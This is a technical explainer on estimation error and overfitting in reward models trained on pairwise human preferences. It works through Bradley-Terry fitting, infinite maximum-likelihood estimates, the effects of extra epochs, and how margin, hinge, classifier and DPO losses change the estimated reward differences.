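# Overfitting and estimation error in reward models trained on pairwise human feedback with regularisation

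## How a reward model is fitted to pairwise choices

A reward model is a function r(x, a) that assigns a numerical score to a response a to a prompt x. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to human judgements and then train or steer a language model towards responses with high scores. The judgements are usually comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

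Nobody observes the true scores, so whoever fits a reward model has to infer them from a finite number of noisy choices. How far the inferred scores can lie from the true ones depends on the details of the fitting procedure. So does the effect on that distance of regularisation, meaning any term or constraint that keeps the fit from following noise in the labels.

### One comparison, from prompt to loss

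Liu and colleagues use an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the responses of many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 answered Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source because political positions can change. The person comparing the two answers chose GPT-4's.

If the person prefers the GPT-4 answer, a, to the other answer, b, the label is a single bit, "a over b", which doesn't record how much better they found a. Some datasets do record the strength of a preference, but developers may discard it. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) dropped comparisons in which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest preference, and gave all the others equal weight.

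Now suppose a half-trained reward model scores a at 1.4 and b at 0.4. The reward difference is

Δ = r(x, a) − r(x, b) = 1.

To set this number against the label we need a rule that turns differences into probabilities. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It assumes that a person prefers a to b with probability

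σ(Δ*), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)).

Here Δ* is the true reward difference, and Δ̂ is an estimate of it. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Negative differences mirror these, so −1 gives 0.27. Chess ratings use the same curve in other units, where a reward difference of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

The Bradley-Terry assumption is stronger than it looks because reward differences add up along a chain. If people prefer a to b 73% of the time and b to c 73% of the time, the model must predict that they prefer a to c with probability σ(2) ≈ 0.88, even if their actual choices differ. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises treating Bradley-Terry as a local approximation to a complex feedback process, which seems about right.

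The cross-entropy loss of a comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigns to the choice the person made:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

In the example, the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. Had the person picked the Zuma answer, it would have been −log 0.27 = 1.31. A reward model that gives both responses the same score has a loss of 0.69 whichever one the person picks, so an average loss above 0.69 is worse than a coin toss.

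Training lowers the average of this loss over all the comparisons, and the reward model with the lowest average loss is the maximum likelihood estimate. The slope of the loss with respect to Δ, the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, is −(1 − σ(Δ)), so a comparison has more influence on training when the current scores fit it badly. The size of this slope is 0.05 at Δ = 3 and 0.95 at Δ = −3, where the rejected response scores well above the chosen one. It never reaches zero, so labels that contain no contradictions can drive the fitted differences towards infinity.

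Comparisons often come in groups. For OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine responses yield 36 comparisons, and the loss averages over them. These comparisons are far from independent, because one person made them all in one sitting about the same nine responses. A dataset can therefore hold less information than its number of comparisons suggests.

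### What the fitted reward is for

Once fitted, the reward model stands in for the human judge. In the usual pipeline, developers sample new responses from the language model, score them, and use reinforcement learning to raise the average score while penalising the language model for drifting from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write this objective as the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution over responses has moved from the old one. Their method skips the separate reward model and applies the same cross-entropy loss directly to the language model, replacing r with β times the log-ratio of new to old response probabilities. Developers also use reward models to filter training data by score, and for best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and returns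 the one with the highest score, without further training.

### Only differences can be estimated

Take any function c(x) that depends on the prompt and not on the response, and add it to the reward: r′(x, a) = r(x, a) + c(x). Then

r′(x, a) − r′(x, b) = r(x, a) + c(x) − r(x, b) − c(x) = r(x, a) − r(x, b).

Adding c(x) to every score for a prompt x leaves the differences between those scores unchanged, so every choice probability stays the same, and so does the loss on any dataset of within-prompt comparisons. Scores of 101.4 and 100.4 fit the South African example as well as scores of 1.4 and 0.4. Collecting more of these comparisons does not help, because none of them depends on c(x). *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that the estimated reward converges to the true one as annotated comparisons accumulate, but for this reason the result holds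 only up to an additive constant. Developers fix the constant by convention. InstructGPT's developers shifted the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero.

Rescaling the scores does change the loss. Tripling every score turns the difference of 1 into 3, which moves the predicted probability from 0.73 to 0.95. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the choice frequencies therefore determine the size of Δ* as well as its sign. That size depends on the assumed curve, whose unit is fixed by convention. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) note in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that one could divide all rewards by a temperature parameter, which they set to 1.

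Does the missing constant matter? For reinforcement learning with the KL penalty, no. Rafailov and colleagues show that the ideal solution of that objective gives each response a probability proportional to its old probability times exp(r(x, a)/β). For two responses to one prompt, this means

new log odds = old log odds + Δ/β,

and c(x) has dropped out again. The formula also shows why errors in Δ deserve attention. With β = 0.1, an estimate that is too high by 0.5 shifts the log odds by 5, which multiplies the odds of a against b by about 150. Real training runs stop well short of the ideal solution, so the figure is best read as the direction and leverage of the error.

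The prompt-dependent constant matters when decisions compare scores across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, pooled the responses to many prompts and kept the 30% with the highest scores, as one might when filtering training data. They took six existing reward models and subtracted from each score the model's average score on separately generated responses to the same prompt. This left every within-prompt ranking unchanged, but the average human helpfulness rating of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Three of the six had been trained on pairwise preferences alone. The offsets these three models happened to learn therefore carried useful information, although the loss didn't require it and an error bound derived from pairwise comparisons doesn't guarantee it.

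### The linear reward model

Most proofs about estimation error concern a simplified reward model, linear in a fixed set of features:

r(x, a) = θᵀφ(x, a).

The vector φ(x, a) has d entries and describes the prompt and response together. In a language model it is typically the internal representation just before the output layer. The vector θ holds the d weights to estimate, and θ* denotes the true weights. For a compared pair, define the feature difference

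z = φ(x, a) − φ(x, b), so that Δ = θᵀz.

Fitting then becomes logistic regression on feature differences, a method that statisticians have studied for decades, with n comparisons as the data points.

Liu and colleagues list the dimension d as 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B, 8,192 for LLaMA 70B and 12,288 for GPT-3. The main dataset behind *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* held about 140,000 comparisons, so a linear reward model on LLaMA 70B's features would have roughly 17 comparisons for each weight.

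A feature that is the same for both responses contributes nothing to z. Zhu and colleagues give an example with one prompt and two responses, whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their difference is z = (0, 1), so the labels carry no information about the first weight, however many people compare the two. This is the prompt-only shift again, expressed as a direction in which θ can change without affecting the predicted choices. A large feature space can have many other such directions because no compared pair happened to differ along them.

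Zhu and colleagues also restrict the weights to ‖θ‖ ≤ B, where ‖θ‖ is the Euclidean length of the vector, and assume that the true weights satisfy this restriction. If no feature vector is longer than L, then z is at most 2L long and |Δ| is at most 2LB. The bound B therefore limits how confident the fitted model can be, which makes it a form of regularisation even with nothing added to the loss. For example, if 2LB = 3, no predicted probability exceeds about 0.95.

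The main weakness of this simplification is its assumption that the features are fixed. Developers usually update the whole network when they train a real reward model, so φ changes along with θ. Theorems about the linear model therefore apply to a language-model reward model only to the extent that its features stay fixed or nearly fixed during training.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

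People who report that a reward model is "good" may mean quite different things by it.

Training loss is the average cross-entropy on the comparisons used for fitting. Loss on new comparisons is the same average on comparisons that were not used for fitting but come from the same source, including the same labelers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that its reward models predicted the choices of the labelers who supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of a held-out group of labelers 69.6% of the time.

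Error in Δ is measured here as the root-mean-square difference between Δ̂ and Δ* across pairs. Preference accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the person chose the response with the higher estimated reward, so it depends on the sign of Δ̂ but not its size.

In a made-up example with two pairs of responses, the true reward difference between a and b is Δ* = 3 for the wide pair and Δ* = 0.2 for the close pair, so people prefer a 95% and 55% of the time, respectively. Ten people compare each pair. By chance, all ten choose a in the wide pair and seven choose a in the close pair. Model 1 estimates the difference at 6 for the wide pair and 1.5 for the close pair, while Model 2 estimates 2 and −0.2. New comparisons use the two pairs equally often.

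| Quantity | Model 1 | Model 2 | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss (lower is better) | **0.33** | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Expected loss on new comparisons (lower is better) | 0.58 | **0.46** | 0.44 |
| Error in Δ (lower is better) | 2.31 | **0.76** | 0 |
| Expected preference accuracy (higher is better) | **75.1%** | 70.1% | 75.1% |

Model 1 has the lower training loss and the higher accuracy, but Model 2 has the lower loss on new comparisons and a third of the error. Model 1 fits the twenty labels better than the true rewards do, so it must have fitted some of the noise. It still reaches the highest accuracy possible here, given that the choices are partly random, because both its signs are right. Model 2 loses five points of accuracy because of an error of 0.4 on a pair about which people hardly agree.

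Loss on new comparisons and error in Δ agree in this example, and under the Bradley-Terry model the expected loss on a new comparison is lowest at Δ̂ = Δ*. But how much a given error in Δ raises the loss depends on Δ*. Overestimating Δ by 1 raises the expected loss by 0.12 when Δ* = 0 but by only 0.017 when Δ* = 3, where σ is nearly flat. A reward model can therefore predict choices well on pairs where one response is strongly preferred, even when its reward differences are far off.

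Only three of the four can be measured on human data. Measuring error in Δ requires Δ*, which is unknown for human data, so experimenters use simulations in which they choose the true reward themselves. A partial substitute is to check calibration, for example by testing whether people choose the favoured response 73% of the time among pairs to which the model assigns a probability of 0.73. The Anthropic researchers found that reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated, and that models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) found that calibration and benchmark accuracy correlate strongly but not perfectly across reward models, so accuracy alone does not establish that a model is well calibrated.

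In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) make a reasonable case against measuring error in Δ at all. Multiplying all scores by a positive constant does not change which response best-of-N sampling picks, but it can make the squared error arbitrarily large. They also doubt that a numerical true reward means much when the data contain only comparisons, so they measure how often the estimated and true rewards order two typical responses differently. This ordering error can be zero however large the squared error is.

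The argument is convincing for best-of-N, but it does not carry over to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the size of Δ/β determines how far the language model moves. Sriraman and Block themselves show that a small ordering error does not guarantee a small loss of expected true reward. Similarly, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports experiments in which a language model's improvement under a reward model correlated strongly with the variance of the rewards across the language model's responses, while accuracy alone did not reliably predict improvement.

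## How an unregularised reward model overfits

A reward model overfits when its training loss keeps falling while its loss on new comparisons from the same source rises. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) reproduces the problem with only three options, which can stand for three responses to one prompt. The true rewards are 1, 0 and 0, and people choose between the options as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. The dataset has 1,000 comparisons of options 1 and 2 but only one of options 1 and 3. The reward model has no features, just one free score per option, so the 1,000 comparisons of options 1 and 2 give no information about option 3.

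The true difference is Δ* = 1 for both pairs, so people prefer option 1 to either of the others 73% of the time. Write Δ₁₂ and Δ₁₃ for the fitted differences, and let k be the number of times people chose option 1 over option 2. If the one person who compared options 1 and 3 chose option 1, the summed training loss is

−k log σ(Δ₁₂) − (1,000 − k) log σ(−Δ₁₂) − log σ(Δ₁₃).

The first two terms depend only on Δ₁₂, and their sum is smallest when Δ₁₂ = log(k/(1,000 − k)). In 95% of datasets k lies within about 28 of 731, so the estimate falls between 0.86 and 1.15, reasonably close to the true value of 1.

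The last term keeps falling as Δ₁₃ grows, so it has no minimum and the maximum likelihood estimate for the rare pair is plus infinity. If the person had chosen option 3, the last term would be −log σ(−Δ₁₃) and the estimate would be minus infinity. This happens 27% of the time, and option 3 then looks like the best of the three.

An infinite estimate is harmful even when its sign is right. People will choose option 3 in 27% of new comparisons of the rare pair, and each of those choices produces a large loss if the estimated difference is large. At the true difference of 1, the expected loss on a new comparison of this pair is 0.58. It rises to 1.35 if the estimate is 5 and to 2.69 if the estimate is 10. If the estimate has the wrong sign, the expected loss is 3.66 at −5 and 7.31 at −10.

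### Two theorems about the same estimator

Zhu and his co-authors prove a consistency theorem that sounds reassuring, along with another theorem that sounds alarming. The consistency theorem treats the true rewards and the comparison distribution (the share of comparisons each pair receives) as fixed, and sets one option's score to zero to remove the free constant. As the number of comparisons n goes to infinity, the probability that any estimated score is off by more than ε goes to zero, for every ε > 0. The comparisons must link all the options, directly or through other options, because otherwise some score differences would be undetermined.

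The overfitting theorem says that for every n above 500 there is a three-option problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the maximum likelihood estimate has an arbitrarily large excess loss. The excess is the expected loss on new comparisons minus the expected loss of the true rewards. The proof gives the rare pair a share of 1/n of the comparisons, so that it can expect one comparison whatever n is. The probability of getting exactly one is

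(1 − 1/n)^(n−1) ≥ 0.36,

and the probability that option 3 wins it exceeds 0.26. Multiplying the two gives the 0.09. The figure is conservative, since it counts only the estimates with the wrong sign. An infinite estimate with the right sign also has infinite expected loss, so the argument really supports a probability of at least 0.36.

The theorems don't conflict, because the consistency theorem fixes a problem and lets n grow, while the overfitting theorem fixes n first and then considers a problem that is hard for that n. Suppose the rare pair's share stays at 1/1,000 while developers collect 20,000 comparisons. The rare pair then receives about twenty of them, and twenty people all agree only about 0.2% of the time, so the estimate is almost certainly finite. In the overfitting theorem, raising n to 20,000 also cuts the rare pair's share to 1/20,000, so the pair still receives only about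 one comparison.

Language-model data look more like the second situation. A larger dataset mostly adds new prompts and responses, and rarely adds more judgments of an existing pair. Zhu and colleagues describe their construction as a stand-in for problems where the number of comparisons is similar to the number of dimensions and the data cover some dimensions much better than others. They add that with more options the probability of an arbitrarily large loss can approach 1.

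Still, the "arbitrarily large" result requires minimising the training loss completely, with no bound on the scores. In the three-option example, only about one in a thousand new comparisons involves the rare pair. For that pair to raise the average loss by 0.1, the estimate would have to reach about 370 with the right sign or −140 with the wrong one. Noticeable overfitting therefore requires many rare pairs. Zhu and colleagues found it in simulations with 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 options, where the expected loss began to rise as training went on. They averaged that loss equally over all pairs, which gives the rare pairs more weight than they would have in new comparisons from the same source.

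### When the best fit is infinite

The linear reward model has a general test for whether the maximum likelihood estimate is finite. For each comparison, take the feature difference z as the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's. Now look for a direction v in which

vᵀz ≥ 0 for every comparison, and vᵀz > 0 for at least one.

If such a direction exists, moving the weights along it never raises the loss on any comparison and always lowers it on at least one. Any finite set of weights can then be improved, so the minimum lies at infinity. Otherwise, the labels contradict one another enough to keep the estimate finite.

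In 1957, the mathematician Lester Ford gave the condition for a finite estimate in models with one free score per option. For every split of the options into two groups, each group must contain an option that people have chosen at least once over an option in the other. Equivalently, a chain of wins must lead from every option to every other. The three-option dataset fails this condition when options 1 and 2 form one group and option 3 the other, because only one label compares the two groups, so one of them has no win over the other. A dataset can therefore link all its options, as consistency requires, and still have an infinite estimate at its present size.

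A single ranking without ties always fails Ford's condition because no response is preferred to the top one, and a pair with a single label fails for the same reason. In much preference data, each prompt's responses were ranked only once, by one person. If every response had its own free score, the estimate would be infinite for each of these prompts. Estimates can be finite because responses to different prompts share features, so one person's choice can contradict another's.

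Thomas Cover's counting theorem of 1965 shows how many comparisons it takes before contradictions appear in the extreme case where the labels are coin flips. Suppose there are n comparisons and d weights, and any d of the feature differences are linearly independent. The probability that some set of weights gets all n labels right then equals the probability that n − 1 tosses of a fair coin produce at most d − 1 heads. This probability is exactly one half at n = 2d, and for large d it falls abruptly around that point. With d = 4,096, the width of LLaMA 7B's features, a perfect fit to random labels is almost certain at 1.9 comparisons per weight and has a probability below 1 in 100,000 at 2.1.

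Statisticians call data separable when some setting of the weights gets every label right. Labels that partly follow the features are easier to separate than coin flips, so real preference data can be separable even with somewhat more than 2d comparisons. The 17 comparisons per weight in the earlier LLaMA 70B example seem well above that range.

Having many comparisons per parameter does not guarantee a finite estimate. The three-option example has 1,001 comparisons and only two free differences, about 500 comparisons for each, yet its estimate is infinite. Cover's assumption fails there because a thousand of the feature differences are identical up to sign. A large dataset can likewise contain a feature that varies in only a handful of comparisons, all of which happened to favour the same direction. When developers train the whole network, the features themselves can also shift to fit labels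 that fixed features could not fit, so d no longer measures the model's capacity to fit noise.

### How quickly the estimates grow

Every training run ends, so what matters in practice is how far the estimates move before then. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) analysed gradient descent on logistic regression, the method that fits a linear reward model.

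The argument begins with a set of weights that separates the data. From any finite point, a small step in the direction of those weights lowers the loss of every comparison, so the slope of the total loss can't be zero at any finite point. Gradient descent with a small enough step size drives the slope to zero, so on separable data the weights must grow without limit.

A single comparison shows the speed. The slope of its loss shrinks roughly as exp(−Δ) once Δ is large. Every additional unit of Δ therefore takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before. With a step size of 1 and a single weight whose feature difference is 1, the fitted difference is about 6.9 after a thousand steps and 13.8 after a million. The main theorem of Soudry and colleagues extends this to any separable dataset. After t steps the weights are

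θ(t) = θ̂ log t + ρ(t),

where θ̂ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training comparison a difference of at least 1 in favour of the chosen response. The remainder ρ(t) grows no faster than log log t, and for almost all datasets it stays bounded. The training loss, meanwhile, falls in proportion to 1/t.

So training approaches the infinite estimate extremely slowly. It cannot reach a fitted difference of 370, but it can reach differences of 5 or 10, which already increase the loss on new comparisons a lot.

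The theorem also shows that as the weight vector grows in length, its direction converges to that of θ̂, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/log t. Only the direction affects which response gets the higher score. Soudry and colleagues use this to explain why continued training can improve a classifier's decisions even as its validation loss increases.

Their proof covers full gradient descent with a fixed step size, and they warn that adaptive optimisers such as Adam can favour a different direction. Developers commonly train reward models with such optimisers and also update the features, which gives the reward differences a second way to grow. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that Bradley-Terry training makes the lengths of the feature vectors vary excessively between responses. They call this the main source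 of what they term over-optimisation, which is broader than overfitting because it includes poor performance on new prompts and on responses from language models absent from the training data.

### Why accuracy can hold steady while the loss rises

Preference accuracy stays the same if training doubles every estimated difference, because no sign flips. The cross-entropy loss changes because it also depends on how confident the predictions are. Extra confidence barely lowers the loss on a correct prediction, where it is already close to zero, but each additional unit of confidence in a wrong prediction adds almost a full unit of loss.

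Suppose a reward model gets every training comparison right and 72% of new comparisons right, and its estimated reward difference is the same size for every pair. Only that size changes between the rows below.

| Size of each estimated difference | Training loss | Loss on new comparisons | Accuracy on new comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 72% |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 72% |
| 4 | 0.02 | 1.14 | 72% |
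| 8 | 0.0003 | 2.24 | 72% |

The loss on new comparisons is lowest at a size of 0.94, where the model's confidence, σ(0.94) = 0.72, matches its accuracy. At a size of 2, the loss is no better than a coin toss would give, although the model still predicts 72% of choices correctly. A developer who monitored only accuracy would see nothing wrong in any row, which is a good reason to check calibration as well on held-out data, as *From Approximation to Emergence* advises.

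Real training also changes the relative sizes of the reward differences, and some of them change sign. Pairs with an estimated difference near zero tend to flip first. If the true difference is also small, the flip reduces accuracy only slightly, because people are nearly evenly split on those pairs.

In the experiments for *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of how reward models come to favour long answers, accuracy on evaluation data had not fallen significantly even after five epochs, or passes through the training data. Zhu and colleagues also found that test accuracy held up fairly well on a dataset of Reddit post summaries, but it fell noticeably on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. Growing confidence alone can't lower accuracy, so the model must also have ranked more test pairs in the wrong order.

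### What happens after the first epoch

The usual advice is to stop after one epoch. It goes back at least to OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper, whose reward models did worse on held-out comparisons if training continued. In that work, even one epoch could cause overfitting if the comparisons from one ranking were scattered through the data, because each response then appeared in several separate updates. OpenAI therefore put all the comparisons from a ranking into the same batch. *HelpSteer3* (2025) describes a related design for a reward model that judges edits to responses. Keeping two comparisons that shared a prompt and an initial response in one batch slightly lowered validation loss and slightly raised accuracy.

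Zhu and colleagues tested repetition more directly in 2024. They trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on Anthropic's prompts and responses, but replaced the human labels with simulated choices. They generated these choices with the Bradley-Terry model, using scores from a separate 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "true" rewards. Ordinary cross-entropy training began to overfit after one to two epochs, while the loss kept falling under iterative data smoothing, the remedy they propose. Because the choices followed the Bradley-Terry model by construction, the overfitting cannot be due to human choices that break its assumptions. However, the artificial labels limit what the experiments can show about people.

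Many reports from 2025 and 2026 still follow the one-epoch rule. *HelpSteer3* trained for one epoch because Bradley-Terry reward models overfit beyond it, and validation loss was lowest at step 80 of 94, shortly before the epoch ended. *RLBFF* (2025) trained its scalar reward models for one epoch for the same reason, but trained its generative ones, which answer in words, for three. Both papers cite work from 2024 for the rule, so they are better evidence of a convention than of a new finding. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) also trained its reward models for one epoch.

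*Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on its language model, describes the most severe case, a "catastrophic collapse in performance on a second epoch over the same data", and attributes it to memorisation. Cohere instead trained its reward model in two stages on different data, first for one epoch on about 4 million lower-quality comparisons, then in a second stage on about 350,000 better ones.

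Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) varied the number of epochs in *RewardBench 2* and came to a milder conclusion. On the paper's benchmark, a reward model mostly has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The team trained 120 reward models. In the main comparison of epochs, each run started from the same 8-billion-parameter language model and used about 270,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4o, at one of three learning rates. The learning rate sets the size of each training step, so multiplying it by the number of epochs gives a crude measure of how far training can move the weights. Sorting the results by that product makes the pattern easier to see.

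| Learning rate | Epochs | Learning rate × epochs (millionths) | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 1 | 1 | 57.2 |
| 0.000001 | 2 | 2 | 60.1 |
| 0.000001 | 3 | 3 | 60.0 |
| 0.000003 | 1 | 3 | 60.0 |
| 0.000003 | 2 | 6 | **63.5** |
| 0.000003 | 3 | 9 | 61.9 |
| 0.00002 | 1 | 20 | 55.6 |
| 0.00002 | 2 | 40 | 52.9 |
| 0.00002 | 3 | 60 | 49.8 |

Scores rise to a single peak and then fall. Three epochs at the lowest learning rate score the same as one epoch at three times that rate. This suggests the number of epochs matters less than the total amount of training, which fits the theory of growing weights. But nine runs on one dataset can't establish this, and the poor score after a single epoch at the highest rate may have a different cause, such as damage to the language model's existing abilities.

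The gain from a second epoch was smaller with other data or another base model, at 1.1 points on the Skywork collection of 80,000 comparisons and 0.3 points for a reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B. Differences this small may be due to chance, since two of the team's reward models with the same listed settings scored 60.0 and 59.1. The 3.5-point gain in the table is less likely to be. Eight of the 18 best reward models across combinations of base model and data were trained for two epochs, so a fixed limit of one looks too strict as a general rule.

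These results don't contradict the earlier reports of rising loss, because Malik and colleagues measured which responses scored highest, and used prompts from different sources than the training data. One domain in their benchmark, called Ties, does test the size of reward differences, by checking whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among equally correct ones. But doubling every score would double both the gap and the spread, so the check can't detect a reward model whose differences are all too large. At the two lower learning rates, the Ties score kept rising through the third epoch. A second or third epoch could therefore improve the ranking of responses while pushing Δ̂ further from Δ*. Someone who plans to use the reward differences themselves would need to measure the loss or the calibration to find out whether this has happened.

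## How the training objective changes the error

The infinite estimates in the previous section came from the cross-entropy loss as well as from the data. Other losses give different estimates of the reward difference from the same labels, and some of these estimates are finite whatever the labels are. The table below compares the losses on a single pair of responses, a and b, where people prefer a with probability p. With unlimited labels, the estimate under each loss is the difference that minimises the expected loss. In the second column, Δ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The remaining columns give the estimate of r(x, a) − r(x, b).

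| Objective | Loss on one comparison | p = 50% | p = 73% | p = 95% | p = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log σ(Δ) | 0 | 1 | 3 | ∞ |
| Cross-entropy with a margin of 1 | −log σ(Δ − 1) | 0 | 1.65 | 3.96 | ∞ |
| Hinge with a margin of 1 | max(0, 1 − Δ) | −1 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 or more |
| Classifier on single responses | −log σ(r(x, chosen)) − log σ(−r(x, rejected)) | 0 | 2 | 6 | ∞ |
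| IPO | (Δ − ½)² | 0 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model the true differences are 0, 1, 3 and infinity, so only cross-entropy gets all of them right.

### Cross-entropy and the noise in a single label

The expected cross-entropy loss on the pair is −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ), where Δ now means r(x, a) − r(x, b). Its slope is σ(Δ) − p, which is zero when

Δ = log(p/(1 − p)).

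The estimate is therefore the log odds of the human preference. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this for all pairs at once, provided that the predictor may assign any number to any pair. A reward model is more constrained, because the reward difference between responses A and C must equal the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that if human preferences don't fit this pattern, the fit converges to the Bradley-Terry model closest to them in KL divergence. More labels do not remove the error that remains.

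With m labels on the pair, the estimated reward difference is the log odds of the observed share who prefer a. Its standard error is roughly 1/√(m·p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that a person prefers a. The estimate becomes less precise as people agree more. With 100 labels, the standard error is 0.20 when people split evenly, 0.46 when 95% of them prefer a, and 1.0 when 99% do.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) derive a bound for neural reward models that contains the same factor, in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, the conference version of *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models*. The bound converts an error in the predicted probability into an error in Δ by multiplying it by 1/(p(1 − p)), for some p between the true and predicted probabilities. The multiplier is 4 when p is 50%, 21 at 95% and 101 at 99%. They conclude that developers should compare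 responses that are fairly close in reward.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, recommend nearly the opposite. They suggest keeping only pairs with large and consistent reward differences, where a single label is less misleading. Most datasets contain one label per pair, so the loss treats a 60% preference and a 99% preference alike. Lin and colleagues calculate that estimating the preference probability p to within 0.1 would take between 28 and 97 labels per pair when p lies between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the confidence required, which is too expensive.

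Their argument concerns the gap between the loss computed from one label and the loss computed from the true p, not the error in Δ. Their formula for this gap also contains the average squared reward difference as a factor, which grows as the pairs get wider. The formula therefore favours wide pairs less clearly than the recommendation suggests.

Each position is partly right for a linear reward model with a single weight. One comparison gives z²p(1 − p) of information about the weight, where z is the feature difference and p is the preference probability. This is small for very close pairs, where z is small, and for very wide pairs, where almost everybody agrees and p is near 0 or 1. It is largest for fairly wide pairs, with |Δ*| at about 2.4, which corresponds to a preference of about 92%.

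### What a margin does

Some developers subtract a margin from Δ inside the loss, so that the loss is low only when the chosen response scores clearly higher than the rejected one. With unlimited labels, a fixed margin of 1 raises the estimate to 1.65 when the true difference is 1 and to 3.96 when it is 3. As p approaches 1, the estimate exceeds the true difference by almost the whole margin. With a margin, σ(Δ̂) is therefore too close to 0 or 1 to be read as the probability of a human choice.

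A margin is easier to justify when it varies with a rating of how much better the chosen response is, because the rating adds information that the choice alone does not give. Neither a fixed nor a varying margin prevents infinite estimates. With a margin of 1, for example, the loss −log σ(Δ − 1) keeps falling as the reward difference Δ grows.

The hinge loss has finite solutions even for unanimous labels. It is zero once the chosen response's reward leads by 1, so training does not widen the gap further. However, the estimate hardly reflects p. Preferences of 55% and 95% both lead to an estimate of 1, unless noise in the labels flips it to −1. With eleven labels on a pair where p = 55%, most of the labels favour the wrong response 37% of the time. The hinge loss suits someone who needs only the order of two responses, and even then it gives a narrow majority the same estimate as a wide one.

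### Classifying responses one at a time

Sun and colleagues ask whether a reward model needs the Bradley-Terry structure. As an alternative, they split each comparison into two training examples, labelling the chosen response "win" and the rejected one "loss". They then train an ordinary classifier to predict the label from a single response, and use its log odds as the reward.

If the classifier puts the winner above 50% and the loser below 50%, it also orders them correctly. The share of misordered pairs therefore can't exceed the sum of the error rates on winners and on losers. This justifies using the method to rank responses, although the bound can be loose. For a pair with p = 73%, the best classifier misclassifies 27% of the winners and 27% of the losers, so the bound is 54%, while the true share of misordered pairs is 27%.

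With unlimited data, the classifier estimates how often a response wins against the responses it was compared with, so the size of Δ̂ depends on the choice of opponents. If a and b are compared only with each other and a wins 73% of the time, a has log odds of 1 and b has log odds of −1. The estimated difference is 2, twice the true one. If both had instead been compared with the same third response, the estimated difference would have been 1. Near-deterministic labels cause the same problem as in pairwise cross-entropy, because the fitted log odds of a response that always wins are infinite.

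Sun and colleagues compared classifiers with Bradley-Terry training in more than 12,000 training runs, using responses from six language models to the prompts of two Anthropic datasets. The labels came from existing reward models instead of people, with noise that made between 5% and 38% of them wrong. They used each trained reward model to select the best of 500 responses, then scored the selected responses with the reward model that had supplied the labels. The classifiers did better overall and their performance fell less as the noise increased, but Bradley-Terry training did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong.

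This is good evidence about best-of-N sampling with simulated annotators. We can infer little from it about the error in Δ, because best-of-N sampling depends only on the order of the scores.

### DPO when every label agrees

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues that trains the language model directly on comparisons, also estimates reward differences. Let h be the change in the log odds of a against b, relative to the original language model. Then DPO's estimate is

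Δ̂ = βh,

and its loss on a comparison won by a is −log σ(βh). With unlimited data and Bradley-Terry preferences, h converges to Δ*/β, provided that the language model can represent the solution.

Now suppose every label on the pair favours a. The slope of the loss with respect to h is −β(1 − σ(βh)), which is negative for every finite h, so no finite h minimises the loss. Minimising it completely would drive the probability of b to zero.

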